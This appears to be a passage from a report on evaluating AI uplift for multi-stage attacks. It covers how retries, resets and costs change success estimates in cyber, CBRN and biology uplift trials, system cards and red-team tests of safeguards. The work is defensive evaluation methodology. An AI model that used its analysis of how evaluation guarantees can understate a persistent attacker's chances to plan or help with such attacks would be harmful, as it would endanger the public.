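The first option contributes a factor of 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. These factors add up to 1 over an endless list, so they can serve as a probability distribution over the expert's choices. In this method, an expert who chooses the i-th option is counted as supplying log₂[i(i + 1)] bits of information.

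Choosing even the best option halves the estimate, so after ten choices it can't exceed 1 in 1,024, even if the expert always takes the first option and the agent would have succeeded without help. Adding a trivial last step to a task, such as printing a greeting, lowers the estimate by at least half, although it hardly makes the task harder.

Højmark and colleagues tried the method on their ten tasks, with 16 continuations for each choice and three guided runs per task. It underestimated the success rate on all ten, and its estimates correlated little with the actual rates. On the simplest task, repeatedly doubling a number, the model succeeded in 96% of runs, but the estimate was 0.4%. The formula gives that figure, about 1 in 256, if the expert takes the first option eight times in a row.

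A correct calculation would compare the probability of the chosen continuation when the model works alone with its probability when the expert selects. If nearly all the continuations make progress, the factor should be close to 1. The method can still uncover rare abilities that unguided tests would miss, because the expert steers the agent towards them. But a very small estimate may mean only that the task involved many choices, so it is poor evidence that an agent is safe.

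### What can forty failures rule out?

When every test has failed, evaluators can also ask how high the stage success rates could still be. In a preprint dated October 30, 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call such a record a *clean sheet* and work out what it implies for an attacker with many attempts.

The model makes three main assumptions. First, the agent has to pass the milestones in order, without skipping any or finding another route. Second, every attempt uses one unit of the budget B. Third, the agent's chance of passing a milestone is no higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. This is the transport assumption from earlier.

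They apply the model to DeepMind's 2024 tests of whether AI agents could acquire resources and spread by themselves. In a task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unguided tests at each of four milestones. DeepMind reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one run. It made no claim about repeated attempts.

To see what the forty failures rule out, let p₁ to p₄ be the true success rates at the four milestones. An agent with these rates would fail every test with probability

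[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]¹⁰

At 97.5% confidence, an evaluator can reject any set of rates that makes this probability less than 2.5%, or 1 in 40. Among the sets that remain, the product of the four rates is largest when they are all equal. The highest common rate that the evaluator can't reject therefore satisfies

(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 1/40

The exponent 40 is the number of tests, and the 40 on the right comes from the confidence level. The solution is p = 1 − 40^(−1/40), or about 8.8%, so ten failures at every stage are compatible with an agent that passes each stage almost one time in eleven.

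Four stages at 8.8% give a completion probability of about 1 in 16,600 for a single run. Suppose that the evaluator wants to keep the risk of completion over the whole budget at 1% or less. Under full reset, the attacker needs four successes in a row, which can begin at B − 3 places, so the risk is at most

(B − 3) × 0.0881⁴

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. The formula slightly overstates the risk, because a new sequence can't begin while an earlier one is still in progress. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a computer-assisted proof to raise the limit to 185 attempts. At 186 attempts, four equal rates of 8.8% give a risk just above 1%.

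Under full retention, the four successes can occur on any of the allowed attempts. The risk is then 0.8% with ten attempts and 1.2% with eleven.

| Effect of a failure | Largest budget with a completion risk of at most 1% |
|---|---|
| Full reset, by the formula | 169 attempts |
| Full reset, by computer-assisted proof | 185 attempts |
| Full reset, counted in whole runs | 166 runs |
| Full retention | 10 attempts |

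The third row uses a different unit but is consistent with the second. At these success rates, a run takes 1.1 attempts on average, so 166 runs contain about 182 attempts.

An attacker who keeps every success could have a 47% chance of completing the chain in 40 attempts, the same number the evaluators made in their tests. The evaluators would have seen only failures and could not rule this out.

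### How large would a clean sheet have to be?

More tests can lower the rates that remain possible, but the number needed depends heavily on what happens after a failure. For a four-stage chain with a budget of 1,000 attempts and the same limits on risk and confidence, an evaluator would need 64 failures in total under full reset and about 4,500 under full retention.

The difference grows with the budget. Under full reset, the number of tests needed for a four-stage chain grows roughly with the fourth root of the budget, so ten times as many attempts require about 1.8 times as many tests. Under full retention, they require ten times as many tests. For a budget of one million attempts and a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that the evaluator needs about 1,200 failures under full reset and 16 million under full retention.

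Given these numbers, stage tests alone can't realistically rule out success by a persistent attacker when progress is easy to keep and each attempt takes few resources. Evaluators would need another reason to believe the attacker can make only a few attempts, such as a target that detects failures or limits the number of attempts.

If a chain has save points, testing some stages is much more informative than testing others. For example, an attacker might have 10,000 attempts at a four-stage chain with a 1% success rate at every stage and one save point, after the third stage. They have only about a 1% chance of completing the first three stages in a row. If they do so with plenty of attempts left, they will almost certainly pass the last stage. The evaluator would therefore learn very little about the overall risk from more tests of the last stage.

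Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove a general version of this result for small risks and small success rates. The most efficient evaluator divides nearly all the tests equally among the stages in stretches the attacker is unlikely to complete within the budget. This requires knowing where the target preserves progress. An evaluator who doesn't know can assume it preserves progress after every stage, but will then need many more tests.

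### Limits of the guarantee

The figures of 169, 185 and 10 attempts are valid only if the model's assumptions hold. The evidence on the transport assumption is mixed. Results like those of the neuroscience study would make the guarantee conservative, while results like those on *APIFlow-Bench* could make it too optimistic.

A more direct threat to the estimate is that an attacker can take an alternative route that bypasses a milestone. The forty tests contain no information about this case. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the underestimates that Højmark and colleagues found.

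Shared causes can make even the estimate for one run wrong. If a single weakness in the target decides every attempt, as in the earlier example, and each of the forty tests uses a new target, the failures are still consistent with up to 8.8% of targets having the weakness. The chance of completing the chain in one run could then be as high as 8.8%, rather than 1 in 16,600.

Agents can also improve between attempts. If an attacker practised elsewhere until the agent passed each stage 20% of the time, ten attempts under full retention would have a 12% chance of completing the chain, although the original record appeared to limit the risk to 1%. A guarantee based on one version of an agent therefore doesn't cover an attacker who trains it further or gives it better tools.

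The method also applies only if every test fails and the evaluator fixed the number of tests in advance. If even one of the forty tests succeeds, the evaluator needs a different calculation. The method is therefore most useful for tasks far beyond an agent's abilities and least useful for an agent that passes most stages but keeps failing one. The evaluator could decide beforehand to leave an easy stage untested and treat it as certain to succeed, but testing only the other three stages ten times each would reduce the budget under full retention from ten attempts to five.

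## How do stage retries change the measurement of uplift?

The same AI help at each stage can produce very different uplift figures, depending on how many tries the attacker gets and how much a failure sets them back. Suppose a chain has five stages, and AI raises the success rate of each attempt from 50% to 70%.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion in a single run | 3.1% | 16.8% | 5.4 times |
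| Completion within 10 attempts, full reset | 10.9% | 42.0% | 3.8 times |
| Completion within 10 attempts, full retention | 62.3% | 95.3% | 1.5 times |
| Completion with ten tries per stage | 99.5% | over 99.99% | 1.005 times |
| Average attempts needed, full reset | 62 | 16.5 | 3.8 times fewer |
| Average attempts needed, full retention | 10 | 7.1 | 1.4 times fewer |

Each of these figures is valid for a different kind of attacker. The single-run figure applies to somebody who has one chance at a well-guarded target. An attacker who keeps their progress after each successful stage and can retry failed stages with little effort would almost certainly have completed the chain without AI, so AI mainly reduces the number of attempts they need.

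A ratio of success rates also has a ceiling. If an attacker without AI succeeds 62.3% of the time, no AI system can raise that by more than a factor of 1.6. Generous retry rules raise the success rate of attackers without AI, which lowers the maximum measurable uplift. An uplift close to 1 may mean either that AI is useless to the attacker or that the attack nearly always works without it.

### When stage ratios multiply

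In this example, AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, so the single-run uplift over five stages is 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. Retries weaken this multiplication, but it persists when the attacker is still likely to fail a stage after using all the tries allowed.

The next table uses a harder chain, in which AI raises the success rate per attempt at each of five stages from 5% to 7%, again a factor of 1.4.

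| Tries per stage | Completion without AI | Completion with AI | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 595,000 | 5.4 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 1 in 16,900 | 1 in 3,500 | 4.9 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 67.0% | 87.4% | 1.3 | 20.4 |
| 100 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 1.03 | 2.6 |

With three tries per stage, the chance of passing a stage rises from 14.3% to 19.6%, a ratio of 1.37. This is slightly below the single-try ratio of 1.4, and it compounds to 4.9 over five stages. With 50 tries, the chance rises from 92.3% to 97.3%, a ratio of 1.05, which compounds to only 1.3 over five stages.

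As the number of tries per stage grows, the ratio of completion rates with and without AI falls steadily, while the difference between them first rises and then falls. With three tries per stage, AI makes completion almost five times as likely but adds only about two completions per 10,000 attackers. With 50 tries, it makes completion 1.3 times as likely and adds about 2,000 completions per 10,000 attackers. An evaluator who looked only at the ratio would conclude that AI adds more risk in the three-try case, although it adds far more completions in the 50-try case.

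The average number of attempts under full retention is easier to interpret. It falls by a factor of 1.4 in both chains, from 10 to 7.1 in the easy one and from 100 to 71 in the hard one. If AI improves every stage by the same factor, the average falls by that factor too, regardless of how many stages the chain has or how hard they are. Under full reset, the average falls by a factor of 3.8 in the easy chain and 5.3 in the hard one.

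### Help at the bottleneck

AI rarely helps equally at every stage, and retries change which kind of help matters. In the earlier example, four stages each succeed 50% of the time and the last succeeds 0.1% of the time. One AI system might improve only the four easy stages, raising each to 90%, while another might improve only the hard stage, raising it to 1%.

| | Single-run uplift | Uplift with ten tries per stage | Average attempts, full reset | Average attempts, full retention |
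|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 31,000 | 1,008 |
| AI helps with the easy stages | 10.5 | 1.004 | 6,240 | 1,004 |
| AI helps with the hard stage | 10.0 | 9.6 | 3,100 | 108 |

A single-run test would rate the two systems as about equally dangerous, with the one that helps with the easy stages slightly more dangerous. But that system barely helps an attacker who can retry stages, because they could already get through the easy ones. For the same attacker, the other system makes the attack nearly ten times as likely to succeed.

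Help with easy stages matters more under full reset, when any failure sends the attacker back to the start. The attacker must then repeat the four easy stages before every new try at the hard one, so making those stages more reliable cuts the average number of attempts by a factor of five. To judge how much an AI system helps, an evaluator therefore needs to know which stages it improves and whether a failure forces the attacker to repeat them.

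### Giving both groups the same chance to retry

An uplift study compares people who have AI with people who don't. If the two groups follow different retry rules, the study can show a large effect even when AI has none. Suppose an attack has five stages, and each attempt at a stage succeeds 50% of the time with or without AI. If the control group gets one try per stage and the AI group gets four, the completion rates will be 3.1% for the control group and 72.4% for the AI group, a 23-fold difference caused entirely by the retries.

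A milder version of this problem affects part of an attack-planning study led by Amazon researchers, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Non-experts wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used a language model. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another group planned for one day without it, and a third for one day with it.

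The study measures *generative uplift* by comparing first-day plans written with and without the model. That comparison is fair, since everyone had one day. It measures *revisionist uplift* by comparing one group's revised plans with its original ones. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement could be partly due to the extra day. A group that spent the second day revising with only a search engine would have separated the model's effect from the effect of more time.

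When measuring uplift, it is better to count how many attempts each group makes than to fix the number in advance. AI may leave the success rate at 50% but let an attacker make 20 attempts in the time that ten used to take. Completion then rises from 10.9% to 25.0% under full reset and from 62.3% to 99.4% under full retention. A study that fixed the number of attempts at ten for both groups would record no uplift. Both groups should instead have the same time and money, the same rules about what happens after a failure and the same information about whether a stage has succeeded.

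### The cost of a completed chain

AI can also make an attack cheaper while making each attempt less likely to succeed. Suppose a human expert passes a stage in 50% of attempts, at $500 per attempt, and an AI agent passes it in 5% of attempts, at $1 per attempt. A success then costs $20 on average with the agent and $1,000 with the expert, so an attacker who can keep retrying after failures would choose the agent.

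Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, formalise this comparison. They define the *cost-of-pass* of a model on a problem as the expected cost of one correct solution:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / success rate

The cost-of-pass calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and the result is infinite if the success rate is zero. The paper also defines a *frontier cost-of-pass*, the lowest cost-of-pass among all available models and a qualified human expert, and assumes the expert is nearly always right.

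For a chain under full retention, the expected cost is the sum of the stages' costs. If an attempt at stage i costs cᵢ and succeeds with probability pᵢ, the completed chain costs on average

c₁/p₁ + c₂/p₂ + … + cₙ/pₙ

When all attempts cost the same, this sum is the expected number of attempts multiplied by the price per attempt. It is more useful when prices differ, because the attacker can use the cheapest option at each stage. Here is an invented example with three stages.

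| Option | Cost per attempt | Success at stage 1 | Success at stage 2 | Success at stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | $1 | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| Large model | $10 | 90% | 40% | 1% |
| Human expert | $500 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Completing the whole chain would cost $1,500 with the expert alone and $1,036 with the large model alone. The cheapest combination uses the small model for stage 1 ($2), the large model for stage 2 ($25) and the expert for stage 3 ($500), for a total of $527. An evaluator who tested the small model on whole runs would record a completion rate of zero, but the attacker still saves money by using it for stage 1.

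Stage 3 accounts for 95% of the $527 total. A new model that did the first two stages for free would save the attacker only $27. A model that passed stage 3 in 10% of attempts, at $10 per attempt, would lower the total to $127.

The best choice at each stage also depends on the reset rule. In a chain where stage 1 always succeeds and costs $100, the attacker might have two options at stage 2: one that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, and one that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. Under full retention, the chain costs $110 on average with the $1 option and $125 with the $20 option. Under full reset, every failure at stage 2 also wastes the $100 spent on stage 1, so the chain costs $1,010 on average with the $1 option and $150 with the $20 option. Choosing the lowest cost-of-pass for each stage is therefore only right when later failures don't undo completed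 stages.

Erol and colleagues' results suggest that the cheapest option varies widely between tasks. For two-digit additions, a correct answer cost nearly 400 times as much with OpenAI's o1 as with the small Llama-3.1-8B. But on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the expected cost per problem was $2.85 with o1 and $15.33 with the small model, when a human expert was available as the alternative. The models all date from early 2025 or before and the tasks were harmless, so these prices are weak evidence of what attacks cost today.

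They also found that majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer wins, rarely justified its cost. An attacker with a good verifier can spend less by stopping at the first success instead of paying for a fixed number of answers.

The price of the model is often only part of the cost of an attempt. METR recommends counting all spending, including the cost of running experiments, and not just the cost of the agent or the human's time. In the three-stage example, suppose that checking the result of each attempt costs $20. At stage 1, the small model then costs $42 per success and the large one $33, so the large model becomes cheaper. Expensive checks favour reliable agents, because unreliable agents produce more failures that somebody has to check. Handing work from a model to a person also adds to the cost, and the calculation assumes that each can use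 the other's output.

An average cost per success can hide targets on which success is impossible. In the earlier example, attempts cost $1 each, only half of the targets are vulnerable, and attempts on those succeed 20% of the time. Averaged over all targets, a success appears to cost $10, but it actually costs $5 on the vulnerable targets and is impossible on the rest. Erol and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating the cost for each problem before averaging, and an evaluator of attack chains can do the same for each target.

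### A laboratory trial with unlimited attempts

The largest public experiment on AI uplift in a physical laboratory let participants retry each task as often as they liked. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. The main outcome was success at all three tasks of a core sequence.

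Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), which is compatible with AI reducing completions to about a quarter or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because the actual rates were much lower, the trial had too little power to detect even a substantial effect.

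The retry rules resembled full retention with a time limit, since failing one task didn't cancel a success at another. But a failure within a task could still destroy progress, as in one core task that required three satisfactory results in a row. Participants also didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous workflow, so even the 5.2% and 6.6% are not success rates for a complete chain.

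Part of the result may be due to AI helping at a stage that wasn't the main obstacle. On the core task that participants found easiest, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. On another core task, slightly fewer succeeded with AI. Most participants who failed the sequence were held back by the harder tasks, so help on the easy one made little difference to the number who completed the sequence. This explanation is tentative because there were only nine completions in the whole trial.

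AI also seems to have saved time where it didn't clearly raise the final success rate. If people can retry without limit, uplift should appear first in the time taken, because those who would have succeeded anyway now succeed sooner. Participants with AI passed the easiest core task about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts, but Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in time or in the typical number of attempts for the other tasks or the whole sequence. They also divided four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed all but one of those steps.

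### Why the estimate per task can't be compounded

Because so few people finished the sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, a step they took after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success at a "typical" task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range.

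Treating 1.42 as a stage ratio and cubing it for the three core tasks gives an uplift of 2.9, with an interval from 0.4 to an impossible 18. Since 6.6% of participants completed the sequence without AI, an uplift of 18 would mean that 118% completed it with AI. The same problem occurs on the easiest core task alone, where the upper bound of 2.62 times the success rate of 55.3% is 145%.

The 1.42 is a ratio of success rates after weeks of retries, not per attempt. As in the earlier tables, such ratios stop multiplying once people are likely to pass a stage within the time allowed. The estimate is also for a hypothetical new task, so it doesn't apply equally to the three tasks in the sequence. Cubing both ends of the interval assumes that if AI is unusually helpful at one task, it is just as helpful at the other two.

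Differences between people also affect uplift, because someone who is good at one laboratory task is probably good at the others. The trial's planning calculation used success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% for three tasks without AI, and 58%, 85.5% and 63% with it. Multiplying these gives completion rates of 13.0% and 31.2%, an uplift of 2.4. Hong and colleagues assumed that success at the first and last tasks was correlated, which raised the completion rates to 18.8% and 40.4% but lowered the uplift to 2.1.

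The same statistical model estimates uplift for the core sequence directly, so there is no need to compound the single-task estimate. The direct estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. It is less than half of the 2.9 obtained by multiplication, and slightly below the estimate for a single typical task.

The figures also describe novices using 2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a worst case, since models will improve and users will become more skilled with them. Tests on a computer can't simply replace such a trial either. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices with and without AI on questions and computer-based procedures, and examines the point at which AI stops helping or makes them do worse. If that point differs between tasks, one average ratio will again be a poor guide to the whole chain.

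### Attack steps in quantitative risk models

Risk analysts need to turn uplift at single steps into an estimate of total harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a method for this from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. In their models of deliberate misuse, the expected harm per year is

number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × probability that an attack succeeds × harm per successful attack

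The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the necessary steps, each conditional on the step before it. The researchers set the baseline values, which assume no AI use, from historical data and case studies, and experts review them. Experts then estimate how most of the factors would change with AI systems of different abilities.

The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its step probabilities refer to one attack on one target, not to a campaign that may reach thousands of targets. Some steps, such as preparing a campaign's tools, serve many attacks. In one scenario, about criminals who steal and sell login details, the study sets the probability of these steps to 100% because no attack begins until they have succeeded. If an attacker fails at them altogether, the number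 of attacks goes down rather than these probabilities.

Retries can therefore enter the model in two places. Restarting the attack adds to the number of attacks, while retrying a single step raises that step's probability of success. The choice makes a large difference. Suppose an attacker launches 20 attacks a year, each with five steps that succeed 50% of the time per try. If every failure ends the attack, each attack has a 3.1% chance of success, so the attacker succeeds about 0.6 times a year on average. Those 20 attacks involve about 39 tries at single steps. If the attacker instead kept all progress after each failure, the same 39 tries would complete nearly four chains on average.

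Whether the model's probabilities include retries depends on what the experts had in mind. In the study, experts estimate one probability for all uses of a tactic during an attack, and an attacker may use tactics such as moving between machines several times. Experts who remember real intrusions will probably include the intruder's retries, while those who imagine a single try will not. If the estimates already include retries, an analyst who also counts those retries as extra attacks will count them twice.

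Murray and colleagues' models can already represent retries explicitly. They include an "OR" rule for steps where any one of several techniques is enough, so the step fails only if all of them fail. Replacing the techniques with k independent tries of the same one gives a success probability of 1 − (1 − p)^k, the formula for stage retries. A "CHOICE" rule covers steps where the attacker must commit to one technique, for instance because trying another could expose them. This rule could also represent a stage that allows only one try.

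The measure of AI ability is less suited to retries. The experts estimate the effect of an AI system from the hardest benchmark task it can solve, and Murray and colleagues tell them to count a task as solvable only if the system solves it more than nine times in ten. A model that solves a task 30% of the time doesn't qualify, but an attacker with ten independent tries and a reliable verifier would get a solution from it 97% of the time. The estimates may therefore assume weaker AI than attackers who can retry actually have.

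To save work, the experts don't estimate AI's effect on steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. This is sensible if the attacker can retry, because such steps rarely stop them. In a single run, however, the omitted effects can compound. Raising one step from 85% to 100% makes an attack 1.2 times as likely to succeed, and raising five makes it 2.3 times as likely.

The companion study also separates the increase in an attack's chance of success from *volume uplift*, the increase in the total number of attacks. The number of attacks per attacker was not the largest cause of the change in risk in any of its scenarios. This is only weak evidence that retries are unimportant, because a retry within an attack would be counted in the attack's chance of success. Most of the estimates also came from a language model playing different experts. Human experts supplied the estimates for only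 one scenario, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### From uplift trials to thresholds

AI developers use uplift evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. A threshold stated as a ratio is ambiguous unless the developer specifies the retry rule. If the threshold were a twofold uplift, the AI system that raises the success rate of each of five stages from 50% to 70% would exceed it when measured by success on single runs, where the uplift is 5.4 times. It would not exceed it when measured by the average number of attempts under full retention, where the uplift is 1.4 times.

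Most published trials can't show how retries change uplift, because they score written plans instead of attempts to carry them out. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, and another could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders scored the key steps of each plan. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined.

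A ratio of plan scores is not a ratio of success rates. Suppose AI raises the average score for each of five necessary steps from 60% to 80%, a 1.3-fold increase. If these scores were success rates per attempt, the chance of completing all five steps in a single run would rise 4.2-fold. With full retention, where a failure doesn't undo completed steps, the average number of attempts needed would fall by a factor of 1.3. A written plan can't show which figure is closer to the real uplift, because writing it doesn't test how its author recovers from failure.

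Gupta and colleagues come closer to measuring a chain. Their specialists estimate the probability of success for each part of the plan and, separately, for the whole attack, so readers can check whether the probabilities for the parts multiply to the probability for the whole. But the rubric defines success at a step as completing it, with no set number of tries. Two specialists could therefore give different probabilities for the same plan if they assume different numbers of tries.

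Gupta and colleagues also insist on setting the criteria before the study starts. They call uplift "material" only if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. By this standard, they confirmed uplift only for radiological attacks, even though some AI-assisted plans in other areas contained instructions that specialists rated as equal to an expert's.

Anthropic's system cards summarise the outcome as a category or a judgement. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern the production of known chemical or biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern new ones. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic considers the uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons "limited", though it notes uncertainty. Neither summary gives a ratio or a retry rule that an outsider could use to recalculate uplift for a more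 persistent attacker.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes the CB-2 threshold as whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need, so the question is less about novices. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace that expertise. The review notes that this decision depends heavily on evaluations that require a lot of human work. Because these evaluations take so much work to repeat, it is hard to collect enough attempts at each stage to estimate what a team with time and money could achieve by retrying.

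## What should a test of a long attack chain report?

A test of a long attack chain should report the success rate at each stage, the number of attempts behind each rate, and how much progress an attacker would lose after a failure. Completion rate and average progress aren't enough, because two agents can match on both and still pose very different risks.

### What each measure shows

Suppose evaluators run two agents ten times each on a five-stage chain, and every run ends at its first failure. Of agent A's ten runs, 8 pass the first stage, 6 the second, 4 the third, 2 the fourth and 1 the fifth. For agent B, the numbers are 9, 9, 1, 1 and 1.

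| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that finished | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| pass@3 over whole runs | 30% | 30% |
| Average stages passed | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Furthest stage passed | 5 | 5 |
| Success rate at each stage | 80%, 75%, 67%, 50%, 50% | 90%, 100%, 11%, 100%, 100% |
| Average attempts needed, full reset | 30 | 30 |
| Average attempts needed, full retention | 8.1 | 13.1 |
| Completion with five tries per stage | 93% | 45% |

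Only the stage success rates show that agent B has a bottleneck at stage 3. The last three rows assume that the measured rates are correct, attempts are independent, and successes at separate stages would work together in one chain. Agent B's 100% at each of the last two stages comes from a single run, so a reader needs the counts as well as the percentages.

The figures for full reset are equal because the effort under full reset depends only on the completion rate and the average number of stages passed. A run that stops at its first failure contains one attempt for each stage passed, plus the failed one if it doesn't finish. The average here is 2.1 + 0.9 = 3 attempts per run, and one run in ten finishes, so the attacker needs 30 attempts on average. Estimating the effort under full retention requires more than the completion rate and the average number of stages passed.

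Agents can rank differently by the furthest step they reach than by the average number of steps they complete. Anthropic reports AISI's findings on Doing Life, a 23-step range with some basic defences that no model had solved by July 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached step 22, one step further than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, but completed fewer steps on average than either. The furthest step matters more for an attacker who can save a position and resume from it, because after one good run only the end of the chain is left to solve. But the furthest step often depends on a single run and tends to rise with the number of runs, so comparing agents by it is fair only if they had the same number of runs.

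Evaluators can often calculate stage rates from results they already publish. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Each model had 250 tries, five on each of 50 types of crash. Claude Opus 4.8 made at least partial progress in 172 tries and finished in 22, so it completed 13% of the attacks that got partway. Opus 5 completed 60% (131 of 218) and Mythos 5 completed 98% (221 of 225). Opus 5 and Mythos 5 got partway about equally often, so nearly all the difference between them came from how often they finished. Separate results for each type of crash would also show whether retries help on the hard ones.

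### Spending more in one run or across several

An evaluator can use either of two methods to measure how success depends on the number of tokens an agent uses. One is to let agents work up to a high limit, such as 100 million tokens, and record their progress along the way. The other is to start separate runs with different limits. The results can differ, because an agent that expects to have 100 million tokens might use the first 10 million to explore the network, while an agent with only 10 million might attack immediately. The early part of a long run could then understate what an attacker can achieve with fewer tokens. Evaluators should therefore tell the agent its limit and report which method they used.

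OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how success varies with the number of tokens used within a run and with the number of runs. On ExploitGym, a collection of 869 known software flaws, OpenAI plots the share of successful attacks against the number of tokens produced. On SRE-Bench, where models work out how programs function without seeing their source code, it reports pass@1 and pass@4. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the SRE-Bench challenges within four trials, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about a quarter as many tokens. The pass@4 token count includes all four trials, which is appropriate because an attacker's failed attempts also use tokens.

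Neither measure covers an attacker who continues from a saved position. With 400 million tokens, an attacker could make one long run, four separate runs of 100 million, or one run of 100 million followed by three fresh attempts from the furthest point it reached. Comparing all three options on the same chain would directly measure the benefit of keeping progress.

### What evaluators report now

Older evaluations of cyber capability often used more tries per task than recent ones. Wei and colleagues list 10 tries for OpenAI's o1 in a 2024 test by the UK and US AI safety institutes. For 2025, they list 12 for OpenAI's o3 and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 12 refers to pass@12, which OpenAI estimated from 16 tries. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used four or five tries on several of their main cyber benchmarks, while AISI used ten on a cyber range. Many of the newer tasks take much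 longer, so each try costs more.

The number of tries affects scores even when the measures have the same name. OpenAI and Anthropic both report a "Cap" percentage on ExploitBench, which combines partial successes from different tries at the same flaw. OpenAI combines five tries and gives full marks if any of them achieves the final goal. Anthropic combines three tries chosen at random from five. A model with a 20% chance per try of reaching some level has a 49% chance of reaching it within three tries and a 67% chance within five. Astra's 100% is therefore not directly comparable with the 70% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5, although Astra may well be better.

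*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows why a test should report both an average and a best result. It tested six AI systems on real web applications and eight simulated company networks, with three runs per task. On the networks, GPT-5.5 solved 31.7% of tasks in an average run and 43.9% in at least one of the three. An analyst who applied the retry formula to the average alone would have predicted 68% instead of 43.9%. The paper calls the average over single runs "Pass@3 (Avg.)", which can confuse readers because it is not pass@3 in the usual sense.

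The network tests give the agent access that it would otherwise have to gain first, and the web tests measure how well it can gain such access. But multiplying the 31.7% by GPT-5.5's 16.1% on the web tests would not give the chance of a complete attack, because the two sets of tests use different targets and both percentages are based on individual tasks instead of completed chains.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is better suited to comparing stages with whole attacks because it describes each scenario as an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. Evaluators can test a single task, a sequence of steps along one branch, or a full campaign with several possible routes. The tree also helps them notice when an agent bypasses a stage they thought necessary. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% and at least one success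 on 9 of 10 scenarios. It doesn't break these results down by stage or give the number of tries per scenario, so readers can't calculate what an attacker who retries stages would achieve.

Restarting an agent from a saved point in a failed run is not standard in these capability tests. The closest case is an OpenAI exercise in which Astra spent 29 hours developing a working attack on a browser. Experts then found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public release. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. The earlier work probably saved time, but it's impossible to tell how much from a single case with no fresh start for comparison.

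Developers already allow for persistent attackers when they test safeguards. In one Anthropic test, an automated attacker could call the protected model up to 400 times, learn when the safeguards had blocked it, and return to an earlier state to try something else. The attacker rarely succeeded against Opus 5. In some of OpenAI's tests, a safeguard passes only if it withstands every attack in the attacker's budget. Capability tests could use the same rules, so developers can see what a persistent attacker would gain if the safeguards failed.

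### Finding out why an attempt failed

An agent can fail a stage because it lacks the skill, because it refuses or because a tool breaks. The cause matters more when an evaluator uses the stage's success rate to estimate the effect of retries. Suppose an agent passes a stage in 4 of 20 tries, refuses in 8, is stopped by a broken tool in 3 and fails for lack of skill in 5. The success rate is 20% if every try counts, and 4 of 9, or 44%, if refusals and broken tools are left out. On a chain of five such stages with up to five tries at each, the first rate gives a 14% chance of completing the chain and the second gives 76%.

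Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators can't make such distinctions from pass or fail scores. They cite benchmarks on which tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and note that some models refuse without saying so, by ceasing to engage. In their own study of τ-bench's airline tasks, errors and ambiguities in the tasks lowered the measured pass^5 by nearly 50%.

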